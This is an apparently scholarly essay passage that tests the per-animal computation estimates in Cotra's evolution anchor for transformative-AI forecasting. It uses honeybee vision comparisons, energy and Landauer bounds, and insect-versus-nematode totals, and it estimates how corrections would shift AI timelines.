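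Better measurements could still show that worms depend on processes that take a lot of computation to model, so the lack of data does not prove that a low figure is correct. The worm's unexplained behaviour is therefore weak evidence for either a high or a low figure. Specific errors in simulations of a well-measured animal are more informative.

Shiu and colleagues traced some of their model's errors to likely causes. The model wrongly predicted that a neuron called Phantom would not extend the proboscis. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but that second neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it has no effect. Giving neurons a background firing rate would fix this with very little extra arithmetic, but someone would have to measure the rates. The model also failed to predict the role of a neuron called Usnea, which probably releases neuropeptides.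 By the estimate above, simulating neuropeptides across the whole brain would take about 2e8 FLOP/s, or 2 per cent of what the model already uses.

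## Checking the figures against behaviour and energy use

Besides using simulations, one can test the estimates by finding an artificial system that does the same task as an animal and counting its operations. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. One can also start from the energy that a nervous system uses.

The functional method is the older of the two. In the 1980s and 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the human retina with computer vision programs. In his 1998 version, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He scaled his estimates for animals by the size of their nervous systems.

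At that rate, each cubic millimetre of brain performs about 7e7 instructions per second. A fruit fly's brain would perform 3e6, a honeybee's 7e7 and a mouse's 3e10. The middle estimates above are more than a thousand times higher for the two insects and about 24 times higher for the mouse. Moravec's scaling is now mainly of historical interest because it assumes that all brain tissue is alike, when a fly's brain has about 60 times as many neurons per cubic millimetre as a human's.

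### Honeybees and image classifiers

Cotra's report makes a more recent comparison of this kind, arguing that computer vision models are about as capable as bees at visual tasks and use a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted on LessWrong as guicost, tested this claim in 2021. Shor chose few-shot image classification, which researchers have studied in both bees and machines. In this task, the learner sees only a few examples of each category before sorting new pictures.

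The bee results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained about 20 marked bees to fly through a maze with three chambers. At the entrance, each bee passed a sample picture. In the last chamber it faced four more: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. The picture that matched the sample had sugar water behind it. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees went first to the matching picture 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They did equally well with pictures they had never seen.

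In the hardest test, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, and the bees had to find the one from the same category. They chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, although their training had rewarded only exact matches. When all the pictures were the same, the bees chose at random, which rules out the smell of the sugar as a clue. Shor thinks poor eyesight explains many of the errors, because the bees would have seen each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

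Shor compared the bees with a network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It sorts images of 32 by 32 pixels into five categories after seeing one example of each, and gets 72.8 per cent right. By Shor's conversion, the bees' 60 per cent with four categories is equivalent to about 55 per cent with five. Other networks reached 90 per cent, but Shor wanted the one closest to the bees' accuracy.

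Shor estimated the bee's computation with Carlsmith's formula and human values for each neuron and synapse:

1e9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3e9 FLOP/s

1e6 neurons × 10,000 FLOP/s = 1e10 FLOP/s

The total of 1.3e10 FLOP/s is within the range of 4e9 to 2e12 given above for the bee, and about an eighth of the middle value. The mushroom bodies contain about a third of the bee's neurons, so Shor assigned a third of the computation to the task. A bee visit took less than 30 seconds, and Shor guessed that the bee spent five seconds choosing a picture, which gives 2e10 FLOP per picture. The network did at least as well as the bees, and Shor estimated that it used 2e7 FLOP per picture, about 1,000 times less.

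Shor then assumed that an AI system might need 1,000 times less computation than a human brain for the same work. This assumption moved the median date for transformative AI in Cotra's forecast from about 2050 to 2035. Shor advised readers to move it only to about 2045, because the comparison was so uncertain.

The figure for the network is probably much too low. Shor scaled it from ResNet-18 by number of layers and image size. But ResNet-18 shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height before most of its layers, while Lee and colleagues' network begins at full resolution. Their network has four blocks of three convolution layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters. Counting the operations layer by layer gives about 5e8 multiply-adds, or 1e9 FLOP, per picture. With that count, the network's advantage falls from 1,000 times to about 20 times.

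### What else the bee's brain does

The main objection to the comparison is that the network only classifies pictures, while a bee's brain also controls flight. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Shor's post, pointed out that bees also use vision to detect movement and judge distance. A bee may recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere, in which case the 60 per cent figure understates what it can see. Shah guessed that these biases amounted to a factor of about 50, which would reduce the network's advantage from 1,000 to 20 even without the correction to its operation count.

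Shor agreed that this was probably the largest bias against the bees, and had no good way to correct for it. The post uses Carlsmith's guess that classifying images takes between 0.3 and 10 per cent of the human visual cortex. If the same shares apply to the mushroom bodies, the bee uses between 6e7 and 2e9 FLOP on each picture. Shor concluded that bees would still be less efficient than the network. This is right if the network uses 2e7 FLOP, since the bee then uses 3 to 100 times as much. If the network uses 1e9, the bee could use anything from a seventeenth as much to twice as much, so the comparison does not show which needs less computation.

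Another commenter on the post noted that programmers can often reduce the work a trained network does by a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, which would mean the task needs less computation than the network's operation count suggests. A different commenter objected that the comparison leaves out training the network, which takes most of the computation. Bees learn new tasks from far fewer examples than networks do, though evolution may have given them a head start.

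The estimate also leaves out the optic lobes, which contain about half of the bee's neurons and process the image before the mushroom bodies do. Including them would raise the bee's total by up to a factor of three.

The comparison cannot confirm the bee's FLOP/s as it stands, because that number went into it as an assumption. Turned around, it gives an independent estimate. A network that spends 1e9 FLOP on a picture over five seconds uses 2e8 FLOP/s. If this represents 0.3 to 10 per cent of the mushroom bodies' work, and the mushroom bodies do a third of the brain's, the whole brain needs:

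2e8 ÷ 0.1 × 3 = 6e9 FLOP/s

2e8 ÷ 0.003 × 3 = 2e11 FLOP/s

This range is inside the one built from neurons and synapses, and includes the middle value of 1e11. With Shor's lower count for the network, the result is 1e8 to 4e9, which overlaps only the bottom of the neuron-and-synapse range. The five-second decision time is also a guess, and a bee that decides in half a second would need ten times as many FLOP/s. The functional method therefore gives some support to a figure between 1e9 and 1e12 FLOP/s for the bee, but it cannot narrow the estimate further.

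### A small model of bee vision

A network built for photographs may use more computation than necessary to do what a bee does. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) describes a model based on the bee's anatomy. It has 5,625 light receptors, which feed 625 neurons in the first layer of the visual system, 250 in the second and 50 in the third. The last 50 feed a model of the mushroom bodies, where a single output neuron responds less to a pattern that has brought a reward.

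The simulated bee scans a pattern from left to right, as a moving bee would, in five overlapping snapshots. Delays between the layers make the five signals arrive together. Before any training with rewards, the model processed 50,000 sequences from pictures of flowers and natural scenes. Its third-layer neurons came to respond to edges at particular angles, as some neurons in real insects do.

The researchers tested whether the model could tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. It chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time when it scanned only the lower half of the pattern, as real bees tend to, but only 60 to 63 per cent when it scanned the whole pattern. Without movement it was correct 60 per cent of the time. The model also learned to tell human faces apart, and failed when they were upside down, as honeybees do. It could still recognise faces when the third layer had 36 neurons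 instead of 50, but not when it had 16.

The visual part of the bee model takes only a few million FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for the whole bee. The largest set of connections, between the first and second layers, has 625 × 250 = 156,250 weights, so one scan needs about 3e5 FLOP if each second-layer neuron processes one snapshot. Running the 300 spiking neurons in the second and third layers at 5,000 FLOP/s each adds 1.5e6 FLOP/s. These figures exclude the mushroom-body cells, which need additional computation.

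This does not make the bee estimate a thousand times too high, because MaBouDi and colleagues' model does less than a real bee. It could not learn patterns in which the arrangement of lines across four quarters matters, which real bees can learn. It also has only one eye, sees only brightness in the green part of the spectrum, and does not have to fly. Bees also reduce the computation they need by moving to look at the most useful part of a pattern. An estimate that counts every neuron in the optic lobes does not account for this reduction, though the bee needs many of those neurons for other things.

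### From watts to FLOP/s

Every nervous system uses energy, so we can ask how much computation an animal could afford if it were as efficient as a human. The human brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. At Cotra's 1e15 FLOP/s:

1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 watts = 5e13 FLOP per joule

The next step is to find the power used by each animal's nervous system. For the worm, *Sub-nanowatt resolution direct calorimetry for probing real-time metabolic activity* (Hur, Mittapally and colleagues, 2020) reports the heat given off by single worms, measured by how much each one warmed a thin glass tube in a vacuum. A worm in its first larval stage gave off about 4 nanowatts (billionths of a watt) and an adult about 100. Nobody has measured the nervous system's share separately. In humans it is about a fifth, and the table below uses an assumed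 tenth for the worm.

Whole-body measurements have the same problem in insects. Calorimeters can record the heat of a single fruit fly, as in *Parallelized, real-time, metabolic-rate measurements from individual Drosophila*, but that heat also comes from muscles and other organs. Ants provide a better starting point because Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, removed intact brains from 11 species and measured how much oxygen each brain used over about an hour. In a species with a 0.114-milligram brain, the brain used 1.76 microwatts (millionths of a watt), or about 15 microwatts per milligram, which is almost exactly the same as the human brain uses per milligram.

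At 15 microwatts per milligram, a fruit fly's brain of about 0.04 milligrams would use 0.6 microwatts, and a honeybee's brain of about 1 milligram would use 15 microwatts. A mouse's brain would use 16 milliwatts, based on Herculano-Houzel's figure of 2.9 times the human rate per gram.

| Animal | Power of the nervous system | FLOP/s at 5e13 per joule | Middle estimate from neurons and synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
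| *C. elegans*, adult | 10 nanowatts | 5e5 | 3.8e6 |
| Fruit fly | 0.6 microwatts | 3e7 | 3.3e9 |
| Honeybee | 15 microwatts | 7.5e8 | 1.0e11 |
| Mouse | 16 milliwatts | 8e11 | 6.5e11 |

The two methods agree closely for the mouse, but they are not fully independent, because the firing rates in the mouse estimate were also based on the mouse's glucose use. For the worm, the energy method gives about an eighth of the middle estimate. This is slightly below the range of 1e6 to 2e7, but 50 times Cotra's 1e4. At human efficiency, Cotra's figure would require only 0.2 nanowatts, or 0.2 per cent of the worm's energy. That share seems too small, given that Perl and colleagues found that the brain took between 6 and 38 per cent of an ant's resting energy.

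The discrepancy is in the insects, whose middle estimates are more than 100 times higher than those from the energy method. Even the low ends of their ranges are well above the energy-based estimates. Uncertainty about how much power insect brains use explains only part of the gap. In Perl and colleagues' data, the smallest ant species used ten times as much energy per milligram of brain as the largest. If the fly's brain used 70 microwatts per milligram, its energy-based estimate would rise to only 1.4e8 FLOP/s. Removing the brains cut their sensory nerves, so a foraging ant's brain may use more energy than was measured, but probably not 100 times more.

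The human figure matters more. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives between 5e11 and 5e15 FLOP per joule. At those rates the worm could have from 5e3 to 5e7 FLOP/s, which includes both Cotra's figure and the whole range estimated here. The upper figure becomes 3e9 FLOP/s for the fly and 7.5e10 FLOP/s for the bee, close to their middle estimates. Scaling by energy can therefore show that figures for two different animals are hard to reconcile, as Cotra's are for worms and humans, but it cannot show which one is wrong.

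### Does a joule buy the same computation in every animal?

The calculation above assumes that small and large brains get the same number of FLOP from each joule. This is doubtful because the estimates assign about 5,000 FLOP/s to every neuron, whatever its size, while a large neuron uses far more energy than a small one. A human brain uses about 2.3e-10 watts per neuron. If a desert harvester ant has 90,000 brain cells and its brain uses 1.7 microwatts, it uses 1.9e-11 watts per cell, about a twelfth as much. Even without counting synapses, the ant's brain would then perform 2.6e14 FLOP per joule, five times the human figure.

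Fly photoreceptors show the same effect in a single type of cell. Niven and colleagues recorded each cell's voltage and resistance and calculated how fast its pumps must run to maintain its ion concentrations. The pumps use ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In bright light, a blowfly photoreceptor uses about 7e9 ATP molecules per second. Fruit fly photoreceptors use the least of the four species, roughly 3e8 per second, which is about a twenty-fifth of the highest rate.

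A cell burns about 1.5e-19 joules of fuel to make one ATP molecule. At 5,000 FLOP/s per cell, the fruit fly's photoreceptor therefore performs about 1e14 FLOP per joule and the blowfly's about 5e12. The human figure of 5e13 is between the two. The blowfly's larger photoreceptor carries about five times as much information as the fruit fly's but uses 25 times as much energy, so it carries less information per joule.

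Cells use much of this energy for purposes other than signalling. In the dark, a photoreceptor has almost no signal to transmit but still uses about a fifth of the energy it uses in full daylight. Niven and colleagues found that this baseline use is higher in cells that can carry more information, so slower cells use less energy even at rest.

The best-known measurements of the energy used per bit come from the blowfly's eye. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson reported in 1998 that transmitting one bit takes about 1e4 ATP at a single chemical synapse, and 1e6 to 1e7 for a graded signal in a whole photoreceptor or interneuron. The whole cell uses at least a hundred times more energy per bit because it combines many weak synapses to get one precise signal, and greater precision takes more energy per bit. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), however, cite the same work for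 a higher synaptic figure of more than 1e5 ATP per bit.

These measurements can test the assumptions behind the worm estimate, even though bits do not convert into FLOP. If the worm's neurons use 10 nanowatts in total, each uses an average of 3.3e-11 watts, about three-quarters of what a fruit fly's photoreceptor uses. At 1e6 to 1e7 ATP per bit, that is enough energy for 20 to 200 bits per second. A 50 Hz signal carries 100 to 200 bits per second, at one or two bits per sample. The worm would have enough energy for such signals in all its neurons only if they used as little energy per bit as the most efficient cells in the blowfly study. This is another reason to think that many of its signals are slower than 50 Hz, and that the true figure is more likely to be below 3.8e6 FLOP/s than above it.

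A similar test suggests that the average firing rate assumed for the fly is not much too low. If 54.5 million synapses each receive ten spikes a second, a brain that uses 0.6 microwatts has at most about 7,000 ATP for each spike arriving at a synapse. That is slightly less than a blowfly uses to transmit one bit at a synapse. A spike need not transmit a whole bit at every synapse it reaches, so an average of ten spikes a second is possible, but an average of 100 would leave at most 700 ATP for each arriving spike.

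Energy use also varies between individuals whose brains should need about the same computation. In *Brain energy metabolism*, Tait, Chicco and Naug (2024) measured the brains of 51 honeybees after testing how well they learned to tell two smells apart and then to reverse the rule. Bees with larger brains had a lower maximum rate of energy use per milligram, and tended to do well at the first task but poorly at the reversal. The experimenters gave the brain cells extra fuel to find this maximum, so the results do not show how much power a working bee's brain uses. Hur and colleagues found that a mutation that lengthens worms' lives also reduces their heat output. The mutation is not known to change the number of neurons.

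The largest difference is between worms of different ages. A first-stage larva gives off 4 nanowatts. At the human brain's 5e13 FLOP per joule, that would support 2e5 FLOP/s even if neurons used all of it, while the estimate for a newly hatched worm is 2e6 FLOP/s. Either the larva gets at least ten times as much computation from each joule as a human brain does, or its signals are slow enough to need far fewer updates than the estimate allows. The first explanation is plausible because the larva's neurons are very small, but there are no measurements yet to show which is correct.

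### The Landauer limit

Physics sets an upper limit on how much computation a given amount of energy can support. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on temperature. At 25 °C:

1.38e-23 × 298 × ln 2 = 2.85e-21 joules per bit

The first number is Boltzmann's constant and the second is the temperature in kelvins. An adult worm gives off 100 nanowatts, so it can erase at most:

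1e-7 ÷ 2.85e-21 = 3.5e13 bits per second

Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the result erases about 32 bits. If all the worm's heat came from such operations, it could perform at most about 1.1e12 FLOP/s. If its nervous system used a tenth of its energy, the limit would be about 1.1e11 FLOP/s.

Both limits are thousands of times higher than the top of the worm's range, 2e7 FLOP/s, and hundreds of times higher than the 3.6e8 needed for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, so they cannot help us choose among those two figures and Cotra's 1e4. Real neurons use far more energy per bit than the minimum. Even the blowfly's synapses, at 1e4 ATP per bit, use several hundred thousand times as much, and its photoreceptors use at least tens of millions of times as much.

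The highest estimates for the worm are 3.6e11 to 1.8e12 FLOP/s, from modelling each neuron as many Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and 6e12 FLOP/s, from giving each neuron the artificial network that imitates a cortical neuron. The Landauer limit implies that a worm could not perform that many 32-bit operations per second on a tenth of its energy if each one erased 32 bits. A computer might still need that many to reproduce every detail of the worm's voltages, because a simulation can take far more steps than the process it imitates. But most of those steps could not correspond to separate bits that the worm processes and discards, so a less detailed model should be able to produce the same behaviour with fewer operations.

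## How much the figures move the total for evolution

Replacing Cotra's 1e4 FLOP/s per nematode with 1e6, the rough figure reached above for an average living nematode, raises the total for evolution from 1e41 to 1e43 FLOP. The range of 1e5 to 1e7 FLOP/s gives 1e42 to 1e44 FLOP, if the population stays at 1e21 and the duration at 1e16 seconds. But the population could be from 1e20 to 1e22, and the total leaves out insects. There are about 1e19 insects, and by the middle estimates one fruit fly's brain does as much computation as nearly 900 adult worms.

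### A total built from insects

Eight years before Cotra's report, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar calculation that starts from insects and does not mention nematodes. They wanted to know whether computers could soon produce human-level AI by rerunning evolution, with programs that vary and compete as animals do. Testing each simulated animal would mean simulating its brain, so they counted neurons:

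1e19 insects × 1e5 neurons = 1e24 neurons

They multiplied this by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gave 1e25. They meant the insect figure to be generous. It gives every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, although most of the smaller ones may have only a few thousand. The insect population of 1e19 is from a 1952 publication.

Next they multiplied by the computation per neuron and by a billion, since they wanted to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year. Their results are therefore in computation per second. To compare them with Cotra's total, we have to multiply them by the 3.15e7 seconds in a year.

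| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1,200,000 | 1.2e40 | 4e47 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with many compartments | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 1.2e43 to 1.2e44 | 4e50 to 4e51 |

The paper gives a range of 1e31 to 1e44. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. The paper puts models of neuron groups two to three orders of magnitude below simple neurons, and subtracting three orders from 1e37 gives 1e34. Subtracting them twice would give 1e31, which may explain the error.

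The slip affects the comparison with Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP. The printed low end gives a total of 3e38 FLOP, about 1/300 of Cotra's, whereas the corrected low end gives three times Cotra's. With very simple neurons, the total is about 3,000 times Cotra's, because Shulman and Bostrom assume 33 times as many neurons (Cotra's 1e21 nematodes have only 3e23), 30 times as much computation per neuron and three times as many seconds.

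### Do insects outweigh nematodes?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post on how Cotra's forecast has fared, Scott Alexander (2026) says the evolution anchor "assumed away all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error", and adds that this is true. He gives the anchor as 1e45 FLOP, though Cotra's figure is 1e41. He does not explain the higher number, which matches an estimate based on sunlight described below.

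To test Alexander's remark, we apply the same rule to nematodes and insects. The table covers 1e21 nematodes and two kinds of insect, one with a fruit fly's brain and one with 5,000 neurons. The second has as many synapses per neuron as the fly and, in the last row, the same computation per neuron.

| Rule | Nematodes (FLOP/s) | Fly-sized insects (FLOP/s) | Insects with 5,000 neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
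| One operation per synapse per second | 7.5e24 | 5e26 | 2e25 |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, no synapses | 1.5e27 | 7e27 | 2.5e26 |
| Middle estimates for active adults | 3.8e27 | 3.3e28 | 1.2e27 |

The first row uses the rule that Cotra's figure implies, with nematodes at about 1e25 after rounding. Under that rule, insects do more computation in total than nematodes even if they have only 5,000 neurons each, because each of their neurons has about 15 times as many synapses as a worm's. Fly-sized insects would do about 70 times as much computation as all nematodes. Alexander's remark is therefore wrong for the calculation it describes.

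Leaving out the insects causes less error under the other two rules, which count the neurons' own computation. Under these rules, nematodes do three to six times as much computation as small insects, so leaving the insects out changes the total by less than a third. If the insects are fly-sized, nematodes still do only a fifth or less of the total.

If there are 100 nematodes for every insect, the two groups need the same total computation when the mean insect needs 100 times as much as a nematode. That requires a mean of about 30,000 neurons per insect with integrate-and-fire neurons, or about 16,000 by the middle estimates. A minority of larger insects can raise the mean a lot. If nine insects in ten had 5,000 neurons and the tenth had a fly's 139,255, the mean would be about 18,000.

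The limited supply of food energy is a reason to assume small brains in the estimate. Plants and algae store roughly 1e14 watts of sunlight as food, and nearly all animals live on it directly or indirectly. At 0.6 microwatts each, 1e19 fly brains would use 6e12 watts. If the brain uses 6 to 38 per cent of an insect's energy, as in the ants described earlier, the insects would need 16 to 100 per cent of the world's food supply. That is hard to believe, because microbes and fungi consume most dead plant matter.

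If insects instead get 1 per cent of the food and spend a fifth of it on their brains, each brain has 0.02 microwatts, a thirtieth of what a fly's brain uses. That is enough for about 5,000 neurons if energy use is proportional to neuron number. Both shares are guesses, but it seems likely that either the average insect has far fewer neurons than a fruit fly or there are fewer than 1e19 insects. The total for insects is then probably closer to 1e27 FLOP/s than to 3e28.

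Cotra's rounded duration of 1e16 seconds is about 320 million years. That is a fair multiplier for insects, because winged insects have been common for roughly that long. Cotra's own dates imply about twice that time since the first animals with neurons. At a combined 1e27 FLOP/s, insects would have done about 1e43 FLOP in 1e16 seconds, the same as nematodes at 1e6 FLOP/s each.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted on LessWrong, puts the nematodes' share of the anchor at over 90 per cent and calls this a serious flaw because what individual nematodes compute has no bearing on how humans evolved. The 90 per cent is doubtful, since by Cotra's figures nematodes do about 59 per cent of the present combined computation of nematodes and people, and counting insects would reduce their share further. However, the objection does not depend on the percentage, because living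 nematodes and insects are both side branches that did not lead to humans.

Including irrelevant animals only loosens the total as an upper bound on the computation engineers might need, but it makes the total much weaker as a best guess. Shulman and Bostrom made the related point in 2012 that natural selection acts mostly on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in contests between parasites and immune systems. They thought that engineers who avoided such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude.

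### Limits from energy

An energy budget can give an upper bound on the total without a count of animals. In a draft summary posted in March 2024, Ahuja and Schmidt give two such bounds, 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP. Both are below Cotra's 1e41 and far below the 1e43 reached above.

The method began with the forecaster Ege Erdil, who treated the whole Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, the planet has about 4e24 joules a year to spend. At 3 kelvins, the temperature of deep space, the Landauer limit would allow about 1e47 bit erasures a year with that energy. Erdil then made rough reductions:

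- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- 4 to 5 because real systems do not reach the Landauer limit
- 2 to 3 because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution
- 2 because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins

This leaves about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of people, which they calculated by dividing the brain's FLOP/s by the power used by the brain (for the bound of 6e40) or by the whole body (for the bound of 2e40). They assume that an average joule of sunlight reaching the Earth produced less computation than an average joule used by a human. This is reasonable, because about half of the sunlight is reflected back to space or absorbed by the atmosphere, and living things never use most of the rest.

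The bounds are much lower than these assumptions imply. At Cotra's 1e15 FLOP/s and 20 watts for the human brain, the calculation is:

4e24 joules a year × 1e9 years × 5e13 FLOP per joule = 2e47 FLOP

The result, 2e47, is about three million times the published 6e40. Even at 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, the result is 2e45. The written report does not explain the difference. The spreadsheet behind it may keep two of Erdil's reductions, one for energy that evolution does not use and one for falling short of the Landauer limit. Together they lower 2e47 to between 2e39 and 2e41. But the second does not belong in the new calculation, because the brain's measured efficiency already reflects how far it falls short of the limit. Without that reduction, the bound would be 2e44 to 2e45, which is above all the middle totals given here.

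The published bounds are therefore weak evidence against a total of 1e43. (Ahuja and Schmidt's own best guesses by these two methods are lower still, at 2e37 and 9e37.)

Food is a better starting point than sunlight, and it does count against the higher figures for nematodes. An adult *C. elegans* gives off about 100 nanowatts, so 1e21 of them would use 1e14 watts, the whole of the world's food supply. The average nematode must use far less, presumably because it is smaller, colder and often inactive. If nematodes together get 1 per cent of the food, each has 1 nanowatt. With a tenth of that for its nervous system and the human brain's 5e13 FLOP per joule:

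1e-10 watts × 5e13 FLOP per joule = 5e3 FLOP/s

This is half of Cotra's 1e4. For the average nematode to perform 1e6 FLOP/s on the same energy, its neurons would have to do 200 times as much computation per joule as a human brain. The middle estimate for the fruit fly implies about 110 times the human efficiency, and very small neurons may well be more efficient, so 1e6 is not impossible. But 1e5 would require only 20 times the human efficiency, which is easier to reconcile with the food available.

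The same method gives a total for all animals. If all nervous systems together use 1 per cent of the world's food energy, they consume 1e12 watts. Over 1e16 seconds, that comes to 5e41 FLOP at human efficiency, which is five times Cotra's total, or about 5e43 FLOP at the efficiency implied for the fly. The choice of efficiency changes this total by two orders of magnitude, as much as the choice between 1e4 and 1e6 FLOP/s per nematode.

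### Which uncertainty matters most

Cotra's total is a product of three numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

log(total) = log(FLOP/s per nematode) + log(population) + log(duration)

If the three are independent, the variance of their sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. For ranges of the same shape, each variance is proportional to the square of the range's width.

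Suppose that the FLOP/s per nematode could lie anywhere within five orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between Cotra's 1e4 and the 4e8 needed for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. The population spans two orders, and the duration spans about 0.2, the difference between 600 million and a billion years. Squaring these ranges gives 25, 4 and 0.04, so the FLOP/s figure accounts for 86 per cent of the variance, the population for 14 per cent and the duration for less than 1 per cent.

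Uncertainty about how much of evolution's computation engineers would need also widens Cotra's distribution for the evolution anchor. Cotra first combined the uncertainties about the nematode, the population, the duration and the efficiency of machines compared with brains, then multiplied the result by a second distribution for that uncertainty. The second distribution has a median of one, meaning all of evolution's computation, and a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. It is skewed to the left because Cotra thought there was a substantial chance that far less would be enough.

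A standard deviation of five orders is a much wider spread than a range of five orders. If every value in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, its variance is the width squared divided by 12, or about 2.1. The second distribution has a variance of 25:

2.1 ÷ (2.1 + 0.3 + 25) = about 8 per cent

The FLOP/s figure's share therefore falls from 86 to 8 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation with the ranges from earlier sections.

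| Range for FLOP/s per nematode | Width in orders of magnitude | Share of variance in evolution's total | Share after adding Cotra's further spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5 | 86% | 8% |
| *C. elegans*, from slow signals to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 3.5 | 75% | 4% |
| Average living nematode, 1e5 to 1e7 | 2 | 50% | 1% |
| *C. elegans*, central range | 1.3 | 30% | less than 1% |

The FLOP/s figure for the average living nematode and the size of the nematode population are now equally uncertain, so a better census would narrow the range of the total as much as better neuroscience would. The two are probably not independent, because when food is limited, a larger population leaves less energy for each worm, and so probably less computation. The total would then vary less than if the two were independent.

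Insects complicate the estimate because their computation is added to that of nematodes, so the group with more computation dominates the total. The computation of the average insect is also more uncertain than that of the average nematode. Its brain could need from about 3e7 FLOP/s, for 5,000 neurons at the fly's lowest rate per neuron, to 4e10 FLOP/s, for a whole fly at the highest rate. This range spans three orders of magnitude, and uncertainty about the number of insects makes the range for their total wider still.

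Other gaps in the calculation, such as luck, could matter more than either group. Intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and we would still find ourselves on one where it did, so our existence is weak evidence of how many attempts it normally takes. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate by Erdil that correcting for this could add as many as six orders of magnitude. A six-order range has nine times the variance of the two-order range for the average nematode. Erdil also argues that there may be no need for a correction, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence may have appeared within the last 10 million years, too recently to fit a model in which the improbable steps are evenly spaced.

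The computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, an issue Sempere raised, is even harder to bound. Ahuja and Schmidt work out that running the hardware for the video game *Minecraft*, or for a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, over the whole period would take 5e27 to 4e29 FLOP, a negligible addition to 1e41. But one copy of *Minecraft* could not supply sights, smells and food to 1e21 worms. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computation as simulating its neurons, the total would double, and simulating a more detailed world could easily account for most of the total.

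### The effect on the forecast

Although the nematode figure accounts for only a small share of the variance, correcting it from 1e4 to 1e6 moves the whole distribution up by two orders of magnitude, however wide the distribution is. Under Cotra's distribution, there is roughly an even chance that 1e41 FLOP would be enough. If we ignore the skew and use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.1 orders of magnitude, the correction lowers that chance to about 35 per cent.

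The evolution anchor has a weight of only 10 per cent in the forecast, so the overall probability that a given amount of computation is enough falls by about 1.5 percentage points at 1e41 FLOP and about 0.6 points at 1e35 FLOP. Cotra gave 80 per cent of the weight to five hypotheses that need less computation, with medians from about 1e28 to 1e38 FLOP. The last 10 per cent covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt cite, would cut the evolution anchor's weight to 3 per cent because evolution is such an inefficient search. The fall at 1e41 FLOP would then be about 0.5 points.

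Cotra also made a rough allowance for errors of this kind. Engineers could improve on evolution by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability, which is a reason to place the median below evolution's total. Cotra kept the median at that total, partly to compensate for possibly underestimating the computation in evolution, for example by leaving out the precursors of neurons. Raising the nematode figure without reconsidering this allowance would therefore correct for the same error twice.

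A higher total also makes evolution look less efficient. At 1e27 FLOP/s, the world's nematodes would do as much computation as GPT-4's training took in about a fiftieth of a second, instead of two seconds. Cotra used a similar comparison with the game-playing system AlphaStar to argue that machine learning needs far less computation than evolution did. If the nematode figure is too low, that argument becomes stronger, and the evolution anchor deserves less weight.

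In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander reports a reader's objection to Cotra's adjustment for the difference between machines and brains. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, points out that Cotra based the adjustment partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the machine learning of 2020. Schneider-Joseph quotes Cotra's estimate as about 2.5 orders of magnitude in the brain's favour. An error of that size would matter as much as the correction to the nematode figure.

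Growth in computing has affected the forecast more than any of these. Alexander reports, from figures John Crox compiled in 2025, that Cotra's assumptions implied effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. If growth continued at either rate, raising the nematode figure to 1e6 would therefore move the date by only two to four years, even for someone certain of the evolution anchor.

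Cotra had moved away from the higher anchors by 2022. Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) makes two main changes, neither of which depends on how much computation a nematode performs. Cotra sets a lower bar for transformative AI, which might only need to automate AI research, and is more confident that training on short tasks would be enough.
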